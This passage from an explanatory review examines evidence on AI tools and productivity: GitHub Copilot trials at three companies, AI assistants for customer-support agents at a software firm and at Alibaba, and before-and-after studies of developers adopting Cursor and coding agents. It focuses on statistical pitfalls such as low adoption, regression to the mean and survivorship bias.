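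Real users may improve less than this or pick up bad habits, but they may also learn things that a short lesson can't teach. A consultant who trusts GPT-4 on the brand case makes the mistake once, and then the trial ends. At work, a client or manager might point out the error, and the consultant could check the interview notes more carefully next time.

One assigned-task experiment gave people longer to adapt. Borg and colleagues describe a six-week study by Chatterjee and colleagues, in which about 100 people at ANZ Bank did algorithm exercises in Python after two weeks of Copilot training. Participants finished 42.3% faster with Copilot on average, and those less proficient in Python benefited the most. The study doesn't show how much the training contributed, because it didn't measure the speedup among similar people who had just started using Copilot.

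## GitHub Copilot trials at three companies

Three companies gave developers GitHub Copilot for weeks or months of ordinary work, whereas most trials with assigned tasks last a few hours. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined data on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. They estimate that adopting Copilot led developers to complete about 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that colleagues usually review before accepting.

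The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool. Coding agents have since overtaken it, so the 26% result is weak evidence about current tools. The trials are still useful for studying measurement, because many of the developers took months to try the tool or never tried it.

Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, GitHub's owner. The companies designed the trials to help them decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and nobody registered an analysis plan in advance. The public registry entry (Peng, 2024, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*) appeared about ten months after the last control group got access.

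### Emails, training and staggered invitations

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Trial began | September 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Unit of random assignment | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Teams |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, voluntary training, managers' support | Invitation only |
| Longest wait for access | Eight months | Five months | About six weeks |

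At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treated group signed up in the first two weeks, perhaps because many had overlooked the email. Microsoft sent reminders on 15 and 28 February 2023, and within two weeks adoption reached 42.5%. The trial was nearly over by then. AI coding tools had become better known and developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, so Microsoft gave everyone access in April, earlier than planned.

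Accenture added an online training session and asked managers to encourage their teams. Adoption there levelled off at just over 60% within a month or two. Training may have helped, but the faster start isn't good evidence that it did, because the trial began ten months after Microsoft's, when far more people had heard of such tools.

The manufacturer invited every team within about six weeks, in random order. The period when only some developers had Copilot was therefore very short, and it fell entirely within those developers' first weeks with the tool.

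A company would struggle to repeat these trials today. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) explains why Microsoft did not try. Taking Copilot away from a random group of engineers would disrupt their work and push them toward other assistants. Such an experiment would also measure the harm from losing a familiar tool, which may differ from the benefit of gaining a new one.

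### From an effect of access to an effect on adopters

If most people ignore an invitation to use a tool, comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited will show a small effect even when the tool helps its users a lot. Comparing users with non-users would avoid that dilution, but those groups would not be randomly assigned.

Cui and colleagues instead used the random offer as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes whether people use the tool but affects their output in no other way. In its simplest form, the estimate is

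effect on adopters = (difference in average output) / (difference in adoption rate)

Suppose developers without Copilot complete 10 pull requests a month. A company offers Copilot to a random half of them, and 40% of that half start using it. The half offered Copilot then averages 11 pull requests, while the other half stays at 10. The effect of access is 1 pull request, or 10%. If the offer changed nothing for the 60% who ignored it, the adopters account for the whole difference, so they gained an average of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 pull requests, or 25%.

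This calculation gives a local average treatment effect. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed that, under certain conditions, this is the average effect for people who take part because of the offer. It excludes developers who would never use Copilot and those who would have used it without the offer. Developers persuaded by an email may be those with the most to gain, or they may be less active developers with more time to read email, so the average effect for all developers could be lower or higher.

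The result also depends on the offer having no effect on output except through Copilot use. Accenture's training and its managers' encouragement could have made people work differently even if they never opened Copilot. Dividing by a small adoption rate would magnify any such error. In the example, if the invitation itself added 0.2 pull requests a month per person invited, the invited half would average 11.2 and the estimate for adopters would rise from 25% to 30%.

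Scaling up the effect of being offered Copilot to estimate its effect on adopters also scales up the standard error. Before Microsoft's control group got access, being offered Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8. Cui and colleagues scale this up to a 22.2% effect on adopters, with a standard error of 22.0. Both estimates are about one standard error from zero, so the larger one is no more certain.

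The ratio of 3.9 to 22.2 implies that the adoption gap averaged only about 18% over those 29 weeks. Coussens and Spiess (2021), in *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation*, give the variance of such an estimate in a simple case as

σ² / (N p(1 − p) α²)

where N is the number of people, p is the share who get the offer, α is the adoption gap and σ² is the unexplained variation in output. Because α enters as a square, a gap of 18% makes the variance about 30 times larger than full adoption would. By this formula, Microsoft's 1,521 developers supplied roughly as much information as 50 would have if everyone offered Copilot had used it and nobody else had.

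The number of pull requests developers completed each week varied widely even before the trial. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and most weekly records contained none. Accenture's developers averaged 0.13.

### The 26% estimate

The main estimates give more weight to periods when the adoption gap was large.

| Company | Increase in pull requests among adopters | Standard error | 95% interval | Share of the pooled estimate |
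|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Pooled | 26.08% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The pooled figure weights the three results by their precision, so the manufacturer's result has little effect on it despite the manufacturer having the most developers. If every pull request took the same amount of work, completing 26% more in the same hours would mean spending about 21% less time on each.

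Chance is enough to explain the differences between companies in the estimated effect on pull requests. If the true effect were identical at all three, chance would still produce a spread at least this wide about 70% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect might differ between companies. One plausible reason is that Accenture's developers work on many clients' systems and may use less common programming languages, which Copilot would handle less well.

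Accenture had also started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, pull requests fell by an estimated 39%, with a standard error of 37. Microsoft had not logged all Copilot use, so Cui and colleagues had to assume when the control group adopted it. Including the abandoned trial lowers the pooled increase to 21.3%, with a standard error of 9.9.

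### Weighting by the adoption gap

Without the weights, Microsoft's estimate drops from 27.4% to 10.5%, and its standard error rises from 12.9 to 24.8. The pooled estimate without weights is 18.7%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 48% rise.

Weighting makes sense because the two groups at Microsoft sometimes used Copilot at similar rates. In the autumn of 2022 hardly anyone in either group had it, so any difference in their output was almost all noise. The same problem returned as the control group caught up, and by January 2024, 75.6% of the original treated group and 64.0% of the control group had adopted it. The weights depend on adoption, not output, so they don't automatically favour a positive result. Still, whether the pooled result is statistically significant depends on the choice of method, so a plan registered beforehand would have been reassuring.

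Coussens and Spiess studied a similar method that weights people by how likely an offer is to change their behaviour. They show that it can make estimates much more precise but also changes what the estimates describe if the effect varies. Cui and colleagues weight periods, so their result depends more on the effect at particular times. At Microsoft, those are the weeks around March 2023, just before the control group got access.

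Many of Microsoft's adopters had signed up only after the February reminders, so in March they had been using Copilot for a few weeks at most. Although the trial lasted eight months, the estimate is based heavily on developers who were new to Copilot.

Cui and colleagues count a developer as an adopter from the first use onward, even if that developer never opened Copilot again. Early in the Microsoft trial, registering was enough to count. The main analysis therefore doesn't distinguish someone who tried Copilot once in October from someone who used it every day until March, although only the daily user had the chance to learn much. If many people stopped using Copilot, the effect of regular use could be well above 26%.

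### Did the effect grow with exposure?

An appendix by Cui and colleagues looks for learning by separating a developer's first three months after adoption from the time after that.

| Increase in pull requests (standard error) | First three months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 2.2% (2.5) | 10.6% (3.4) |
| Using only the random offer | 32.4% (18.4) | 31.5% (22.2) |

The difference-in-differences estimates grow by about eight percentage points, which is consistent with developers learning. But these estimates depend partly on who chose to adopt Copilot and when. Only developers who adopted early enough appear in the later period, and they may have been more enthusiastic or had more suitable work. Copilot probably also improved over the same months.

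The estimates that use only the random offer show no growth in the effect, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the change between them would run from a fall of about 57 percentage points to a rise of about 56. The effect could have more than doubled with practice, or disappeared, without this analysis detecting it.

Early access at Microsoft created a randomly assigned difference in practice with Copilot, because the treated group could start months before the control group. But most of the treated developers didn't start using it until near the end of that period. This analysis might have benefited more from an earlier reminder and more patient managers than from thousands of extra developers.

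The two methods also give different estimates of the overall effect. The difference-in-differences estimate is a pooled increase of 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and is barely inside the interval from the randomized comparison. This smaller estimate may be biased by differences in who adopted the tool, or it may describe a broader group of adopters than those who responded to an invitation. Either way, an effect well below the randomized estimate of 26% remains quite possible.

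### Tenure, seniority and earlier output

Microsoft also supplied data on how long its developers had worked there, their level in the company and their output before the trial. Cui and colleagues split the developers into two groups on each measure.

| Comparison | Adopted by the end of the data | Increase in pull requests among adopters | p-value for the difference in increase |
|---|---|---|---|
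| Short or long tenure | 81.6% or 72.1% | 39% or 13% | 0.21 |
| Junior or senior | 79.2% or 74.4% | 40% or 7% | 0.13 |
| Low or high earlier output | Slightly less or slightly more | 33% or 24% | 0.65 |

Differences by tenure and seniority are fairly clear for adoption but not for benefit. The published abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* mentions "greater productivity gains" among less experienced developers without that qualification. The same pattern appears in two other measures, commits and builds (attempts to compile the code), but this adds less support than it seems to because all three measures cover the same people in the same weeks and tend to rise and fall together.

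The appendix reports a clearer difference by tenure in the effect of access alone. Being offered Copilot raised pull requests by 15% among short-tenure developers and lowered them by 5% among long-tenure ones (p < 0.01 for the difference). But only about 18% of the treated group were using Copilot in an average week of that period. To raise a whole group's output by 15%, those users would have had to complete roughly 80% more pull requests. That is hard to believe of an autocomplete tool, so some of the 15% is probably noise.

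Even a real difference between the tenure groups would not be evidence about practice with Copilot, because tenure means time at Microsoft. The dividing line fell somewhere between two and four years, so a programmer with 20 years' experience who joined in 2021 could count as short-tenure. Almost nobody in either group had used Copilot before, and Cui and colleagues excluded the one person who had adopted it before the trial.

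Newer developers appeared to gain more from Copilot, perhaps because they are usually less familiar with their tasks. Newer customer-support agents also gained more from a different kind of assistant. But short-tenure developers were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month, so they probably became more familiar with the tool than longer-tenured developers did. Low task familiarity and more practice with Copilot would both produce a larger gain in the short-tenure group, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

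Developers with low earlier output accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.2% for those with high earlier output. This small gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but it could mean either that the low-output developers found the suggestions more useful or that they checked them less carefully.

### Pull requests as a measure of output

The number of pull requests also rises if developers split one change into several, and Becker and colleagues object to trials that count pull requests for this reason. Cui and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company's habits keep the scope of a pull request fairly stable.

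At Microsoft, a 27% increase on 0.86 pull requests a week is about one extra pull request a month. A developer would produce the whole increase by splitting one change a month into two pull requests.

Later studies tested for splitting and did not find it. Using 2025 data, Heilman and colleagues compared weeks when the same Microsoft engineer used Copilot heavily with weeks when they didn't use it. Pull requests that touched seven or more files increased the most, by 70%, whereas splitting should mostly have produced small ones. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, which gave them a reason to split their work. The median pull request there grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer changes can still contain wordier code, and neither study used random assignment. These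 studies make splitting a less likely explanation for the earlier trials but can't show what developers did in 2023.

The other measures from the trials are mixed. Across Microsoft and Accenture, commits rose by 13.6% (standard error 10.0) and builds by 38.4% (standard error 12.6). More builds could mean more finished work, or more trial and error with code the developer didn't fully understand. At Accenture, builds nearly doubled while the share that succeeded fell by 17%, which looks more like trial and error. At Microsoft, there was no clear fall in successful builds, and reviewers approved pull requests at a rate about 10% higher.

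Approval is a useful sign of quality only if someone looks at the code. Cui and colleagues describe Microsoft's policy as requiring at least one approval, yet their data record an approver for only 37% of pull requests, so either the records are incomplete or the policy has many exceptions. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review has since fallen from 89% to 68% as AI reviewers took over. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, reports that in a sample of 2,019 pull requests on public GitHub, mostly from developers using Claude Code, developers merged 95% of their own pull requests and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A larger rise in pull requests in 2026 than in these trials would be weak evidence that developers had become better at using AI, since getting a pull request merged has also become easier.

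## AI assistance in customer support, followed over months

The Copilot trials lasted for months but revealed little about learning, because many developers started using the tool shortly before the trials ended. Customer support provides a fuller record because agents handle a steady flow of similar requests and software logs every conversation. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of customer issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. The estimate in an early version from 2023 was nearly 14%.

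The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and agents got access mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence about current AI, but the study is still one of the best sources on how an effect changes as people gain practice.

### A staggered rollout

The agents, most of them in the Philippines, worked for a company that sells business software to small American firms. They answered technical questions by text chat, in sessions that averaged 40 minutes. The assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant internal documents. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

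Agents got access to the AI assistant after a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran the sessions, and the company had a limited budget for the assistant, so agents started at different times. In an average team, 5% of active agents had access in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare agents who had access with those who didn't, and adjusted for months on the job because new agents improve quickly even without the assistant.

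Before getting access to the assistant, agents resolved about 1.97 issues an hour. Access raised that rate by 0.30, equivalent to about 13% less working time per resolved issue. Chats became only 8.5% shorter, but agents also handled more of them at once. The share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction did not clearly change.

Managers decided who trained first, which could bias the result if they picked agents who were already improving faster. Other statistical methods for staggered rollouts gave increases of between 0.22 and 0.58 issues an hour, or 11% to 29%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 treated agents with everyone who lacked access, which loses much of the benefit of random assignment. They found an increase of about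 10%.

### How the effect changed with months of access

The gain appeared in the first month of access, grew slightly in the second, and then stayed roughly level through the fifth month after access began. This is a much flatter learning curve than METR's critics proposed for coding tools. Support agents had less to learn because suggestions appeared automatically, without prompting. Monthly averages could also hide rapid learning in the first few days.

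The developer updated the model during the study, sometimes monthly, so improvements to the software could have offset the agents' learning or been mistaken for it. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the first-month effect among agents who got access early, midway and late in the rollout. The effects were similar, which suggests the updates made little difference.

The researchers also plotted output against time in the job for three groups. All began at about 1.8 resolved issues an hour. Agents who never had the assistant reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months and passed 3 after five. A third group worked without it for four months, improving at about the same rate as the first group, and improved faster once they got access.

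The third group is the most informative because the trend in its members' performance changed when they got the assistant. The other two groups may have differed from the start. Agents who had AI from their first month must mostly have joined after the rollout began, while many of those without it had joined earlier. Turnover in this industry is also high, so the agents who remain after ten months may be unusually good at the job or content with it.

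Agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time. On average they followed 38%, either by copying the text or by typing something very similar. The third of agents who initially followed the fewest suggestions started below 20%, and their rate rose by more than half within five months. The third who initially followed the most stayed just above 50%. Agents with over a year in the job started at 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the gap closed within five months.

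The average gain in output stayed level as agents followed more suggestions, so it is not clear that they were using the tool better. Skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, but the most skilled fifth showed no clear increase in issues resolved per hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained about twice as much as those who followed the fewest (0.43 extra issues an hour against 0.21). But agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and those who followed the most may have done so because the suggestions suited their work.

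### What happened when the assistant failed

The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours because of technical faults, as when an engineer's test crashed the system. These outages help show whether agents had learned from the assistant or merely depended on it.

Suppose an agent took 42 minutes per chat before getting AI and takes 37 with it. If chats take 42 minutes again during an AI outage, the whole saving came from seeing the AI's suggestions. If they still take 37, the agent has learned to work faster without help. A time above 42 minutes could mean that the agent's unaided skill has declined, as might happen to programmers who rely heavily on AI.

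Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how long chats lasted during large outages because they did not know whether each chat had resolved the customer's problem. When the assistant was working, chats were about four minutes shorter from the first week of access. During outages, chats were not clearly shorter in the first six weeks. In several later weeks, they were eight or nine minutes shorter than before the agents had AI. The reductions were mostly among agents who had followed the assistant closely from the start.

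The delay fits the idea that agents slowly learned from the suggestions, because direct help from the tool would start at once and stop during an outage. The researchers conclude that part of the gain reflects durable learning. That is plausible, but the test provides weaker evidence than its design would suggest.

Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. By the twelfth week after access, the estimated reduction was only two minutes, with a standard error of three minutes. Some reductions are also suspiciously large. In one week, chats were 8.5 minutes shorter during outages but only 4.4 minutes shorter when the assistant worked. If learning explained the whole reduction during outages, agents would have been faster without suggestions than with them. Chance or easier chats during the outages seem more likely to explain a gap that size than the time it takes to read suggestions.

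In the outage analysis, chats also got about two minutes shorter over the ten weeks before agents had access to the tool. If that trend had continued, it would account for about a fifth of the 8.5-minute reduction, although the estimates for normal periods show a much flatter trend. Finally, agents who had logged in before an outage began could sometimes keep receiving suggestions, and counting their chats as unaided would make continued help from the tool look like learning.

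### Learning to use AI and learning the work from AI

A support agent who gets better at spotting useful AI suggestions or correcting bad ones is gaining tool familiarity, which helps only while the assistant is running. The agent may also learn about the work itself from the AI, for example that asking more questions at the start leads to a quicker diagnosis. The agent keeps this task familiarity when the assistant is off.

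Learning the work from AI can therefore shrink the measured speedup. Consider a hypothetical agent who takes 42 minutes per chat without AI and 38 with it, a speedup of about 10%. Three months later, having learned from the suggestions, the agent takes 38 minutes without AI and 36 with it. A trial that randomly switched the assistant on and off at that point would measure a speedup of only 5%, because the skills learned from AI would count as part of the agent's unaided ability. The total drop, from the original 42 minutes without AI to 36 with it, is 14%.

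The support study gives some reasons to expect this kind of learning. The assistant passed on phrases and methods from the best agents to agents who often lacked them. With it, agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained almost nothing. The Copilot trials showed a similar but less clear pattern by tenure. The assistant also saved more time on problems that an agent rarely met (14%) than on those the agent met most often (10%).

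Shen and Tamkin found the opposite among engineers learning a new programming library, who scored lower on a quiz after working with AI. This may be because the engineers could hand over the whole coding task, while the support agents still had to run the conversation and could see how the customer reacted to each reply. Whether AI helps or hinders learning probably depends on how much of the work the person still does.

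### A randomized experiment at Alibaba

A later experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly who chooses to use such an assistant. It covered 5,940 agents at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The other 3,045 worked without it.

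Access to the assistant shortened the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the whole chat by only 1.1%. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. One reason the effects are small is that the average agent used a suggestion in only 29% of chats on a given day. Ni and colleagues used the random offer of access as an instrumental variable, as in the Copilot trials, and estimated that using the assistant in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%.

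Use of the assistant rose over the four weeks, which Ni and colleagues think is consistent with agents getting to know the tool. The increase came from suggestions that agents sent unchanged, while the share they edited stayed about the same. Agents may have learned which suggestions to trust, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully.

The researchers sorted agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows how often each group used suggestions, how its ratings changed, and the estimated effects of access.

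| Earlier ratings | Chats with a suggestion used | Change in treated agents' ratings | Estimated effect on ratings | Estimated effect on chat time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.80 | +0.81 | 5.7% less |
| Second | 25% | +0.26 | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Third | 22% | +0.14 | +0.08 | 2.3% less |
| Fourth | 18% | +0.03 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.16 | −0.28 | No clear change |

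The lowest-rated agents used suggestions about twice as often as the highest-rated. The assistant's diagnosis matched the problem the agent finally recorded about equally often in every group, so worse advice does not seem to explain why top agents used it less. Top agents were also not much better at telling its good suggestions from its mistakes. They used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the recorded problem and 15.5% of those that didn't, a gap only slightly larger than in the lowest fifth (40.4% and 37.0%).

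Among the top fifth of agents, repeat contacts within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines. Agents often handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant seemed to spend longer in other chats before returning to a waiting customer, though the evidence for this is borderline.

### Regression to the mean

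The ratings in the lowest fifth might have risen a lot even without AI. An agent's average rating depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as a run of angry customers. Sorting agents by one month's ratings puts many unlucky ones in the lowest fifth and many lucky ones in the highest. Their luck will usually be closer to normal the next month, so the lowest group tends to improve and the highest to decline, an effect called regression to the mean.

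Luck alone can produce a change as large as the one at Alibaba. Individual ratings there have a standard deviation of about 1.8. If all agents were equally good, with a true average rating of 3.5, and each received ten ratings, their averages would have a standard error of about 0.57. The lowest-rated fifth in the first month would average about 2.7 that month by chance and about 3.5 the next, a rise of 0.8 points without AI. The effect would be smaller for real agents, who differ in skill and received about 37 ratings each in the month before the experiment. But agents with few ratings are the most likely to land in an extreme group by chance.

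A before-and-after change among treated agents therefore cannot show what AI did for each group. The control agents can solve the problem, because their luck changes too. For each fifth, the effect should be

effect = (change among treated agents) − (change among control agents in the same fifth)

The published estimates probably don't fully remove regression to the mean. Ni and colleagues adjust for each agent, each day and some features of the agent's workload, but they list no adjustment for how ratings in each fifth would have changed without AI. In every group, the estimated effect on ratings is also within about 0.12 points of the raw change among treated agents. If regression to the mean were present and the analysis had removed it, these two figures should differ much more in the top and bottom groups.

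The estimates for actual use also look implausible. They imply that going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would raise ratings by 2.1 points for the lowest fifth of agents and lower them by 1.5 for the highest fifth, compared with a rise of 0.18 for all agents. AI may still have helped weaker agents most and harmed some of the best, but the size of both effects is uncertain. This problem does not apply to the average effects or to the difference in how often each group used suggestions.

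Brynjolfsson and colleagues also considered whether regression to the mean could explain their finding that less skilled agents gained most. They measured skill over three months, which reduces the role of luck, and found that output rose among agents of low, medium and high skill after they gained access to the AI. A large regression effect is therefore less likely, but agents' general improvement with time in the job could hide some of it. Sorting agents by tenure avoids the problem because tenure is not a noisy measure, but the analysis then has to separate the effect of AI from the fast improvement of all newcomers.

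### Why support agents have less control over their tasks

In METR's repeat trial, developers could hold back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. Support agents have much less opportunity to do this, because customers decide when to write and what to ask. At the software company, chats went to whichever agent was available, with no further screening, so an agent could not set aside a difficult payroll question until the assistant was working again.

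Taobao's algorithm matched customers with agents based partly on the agents' past performance, so highly rated agents may have received different requests than low-rated agents did. But the algorithm followed the same rules for agents with and without AI, so this does not bias the randomized comparison. A chatbot also handled requests first and passed on those it couldn't resolve, so the results cover only those requests, for agents in both conditions.

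Some selection remains even when requests come in from customers. At the software company, managers still influenced who got access and when. At Alibaba, customers rated only about 15% of chats, although access to AI did not change that share. Agents can also create future work by handling a request badly. At Alibaba, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, so a tool that helped agents close chats quickly without solving the problem could increase the number of chats they completed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted resolved issues, which gives agents less credit for that extra work.

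## Records of developers and firms before and after they adopt AI

Code hosts and editors store the date of every change a software developer makes, often for years, so researchers can follow developers for much longer than most trials last. But developers usually decide for themselves when to start and stop using AI, and those decisions can produce a rising productivity curve even if nobody learns anything.

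Counting output before and after AI arrived, with no comparison group, can be badly misleading. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, counted merged pull requests in vLLM, open-source software for running language models. The monthly average grew 21-fold, from 38 in 2023 to 797 between January 2025 and June 2026. But about 274 people contributed in an average month of the later period, merging roughly three pull requests each. Every contributor merges at least one by definition, so output per person grew at most about threefold, and the number of contributors grew at least about sevenfold. Li and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the growth to AI.

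Even with a comparison group, results may improve with time since adoption for reasons other than learning. Keen or able people may adopt first, people who get little from AI may quit, and the models get better. Users may also move to harder tasks, which would hide learning.

### Success by length of use

Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot equally often. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, and nobody improves. Over the next six months, 40 of the weaker users quit.

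| | Stronger users | Weaker users | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 50 | 65% |
| Sixth month | 50 | 10 | 75% |

Average success rises by 10 percentage points even though no one has learned anything. Following the same people over time shows this, because the 60 who stayed also averaged 75% in their first month.

Long-term chatbot users differ from those who quit sooner, even in their first few sessions. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that people who varied the style of their requests more in those sessions kept using a chatbot for longer. Each increase of 0.01 in their measure of variety was associated with 4% to 6% more expected days of use. This doesn't show that varied requests work better.

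The 5-point gap in success that Anthropic found between long-term and newer Claude users could arise in the same way. In the invented example, a gap of that size would appear if just 25 of the 50 weaker users quit. Comparing people within the same narrow task doesn't rule this out, since strong and weak users can bring identical tasks.

The gap in Anthropic's data can't come from models improving over time, because all the conversations took place in one week of February 2026 and the gap remained after adjusting for the choice of model.

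Long-term users don't seem to have learned much that was masked by harder tasks, either. Their lead in success shrank when Anthropic compared users within the same tasks, which suggests that their mix of tasks was, if anything, slightly easier for Claude. But their prompts were more sophisticated, with the schooling needed to understand a prompt rising by almost a year for every year since sign-up, and they may still have attempted harder problems within each type of task.

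In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) avoided much of the problem by following individuals. They studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024, choosing people who had not used it in the previous three months and so were probably new to it. They compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days.

Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by 0% to 2%. Changes across the whole user base were about three times as large, because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large and were also present early on.

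These results are a strong reason not to infer a learning curve from a snapshot of users, but they are weaker evidence that people don't learn. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Some of the "incomplete" conversations had no task, such as one where the user only said "Hi". Simple factual questions made up about half of all use or more, and there is little to learn about asking them. There is probably more to learn about directing a coding agent.

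### Developer logs and surveys that leave out quitters

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, studied logs from JetBrains code editors from October 2022 to September 2024. They compared 400 users of JetBrains' AI assistant with 400 people who never used it. The number of characters AI users typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users. AI users' monthly deletions also grew faster, by 102 each month compared with about eight for non-users.

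A steadily widening gap could reflect a learning curve, but it could also reflect how the study selected AI users. The study counted developers as AI users only if they used the assistant every month from April to October 2024. Someone who tried it in April and gave up in June belongs to neither group, so the study excludes the people for whom AI may have worked worst.

Sergeyuk and colleagues also measured time by the calendar instead of from each person's first use. Their trend starts before the release of ChatGPT, so it includes months before these developers could have had the assistant. The non-users may have used other AI tools, since the study checked only for the JetBrains one. Typing more isn't necessarily a productivity gain, because a developer may be starting a larger project or rewriting what the AI produced. The researchers say they aimed to detect changes in how people work,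 not to isolate what caused them.

Surveys can also miss people who stop using AI. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of 158 eligible engineers in the first round, 95 completed both. The second survey excluded anyone who had stopped using AI assistants. Those who remained still felt more productive, but reported growing problems with concentration and mental effort. The study had no comparison group, and impressions of speed can be very wrong, as they were for METR's developers.

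### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

In a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the gains disappeared within months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 matched projects that had not. The study used difference-in-differences on data up to August 2025. Projects stayed in the main analysis even if their developers later stopped using Cursor.

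Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, with no clear increase after that. The average increase over all the months after adoption was 2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but this gain also faded. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

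This is the opposite of what a learning curve would produce. One possible reason is that the extra complexity slowed later work. He and colleagues found some support for this, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise roughly threefold to cancel Cursor's effect on the amount of code written. They think it highly plausible that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor once the novelty wore off.

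The gain did persist in months when someone edited the Cursor settings file, which fits that explanation. But developers are more likely to edit settings when they are busy with a project, so those months would show more activity even if Cursor had no effect.

The jump in the first month could have a similar cause, because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a burst of work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, checked this with two products that are not AI coding tools, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers. In the first week after adoption, commits rose by 137% with the subscription and 413% with Docker, but most of the increase vanished within about five weeks. In the long run, they found no effect from the subscription and a 23% increase with Docker. A brief jump after adopting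 Cursor is therefore weak evidence that Cursor made people faster.

Researchers also can't track a person's learning from project records. Half the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so one developer leaving could sharply reduce a project's output. A developer who became faster might also have spent the time saved on another project.

### Learning or better models?

Demirer and colleagues' main analysis follows individual developers, using GitHub records from more than 100,000 of them. They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but was active at the same time of year one year earlier. The earlier date makes undetected AI use in the comparison group less likely. Weeks without commits count as zeros, so adopters who become inactive stay in the average.

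The table shows the estimated increase in weekly commits by time since adoption. The agents in the table work alongside a developer, and their figures exclude commits in pull requests that an AI agent created on its own.

| Tool adopted | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot autocomplete (2022) | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| All coding agents (2025) | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |
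| Copilot's coding agent | 107% | 51% | 43% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 107% | 74% | 94% |

The effect of Claude Code and Codex fell after the first ten weeks and then grew again. It may have grown because developers were learning, but the later columns also cover different people, since the records end in March 2026 and someone who adopted a tool in December 2025 can't appear in the last column. If early adopters gain more, the average will rise as later adopters drop out of it.

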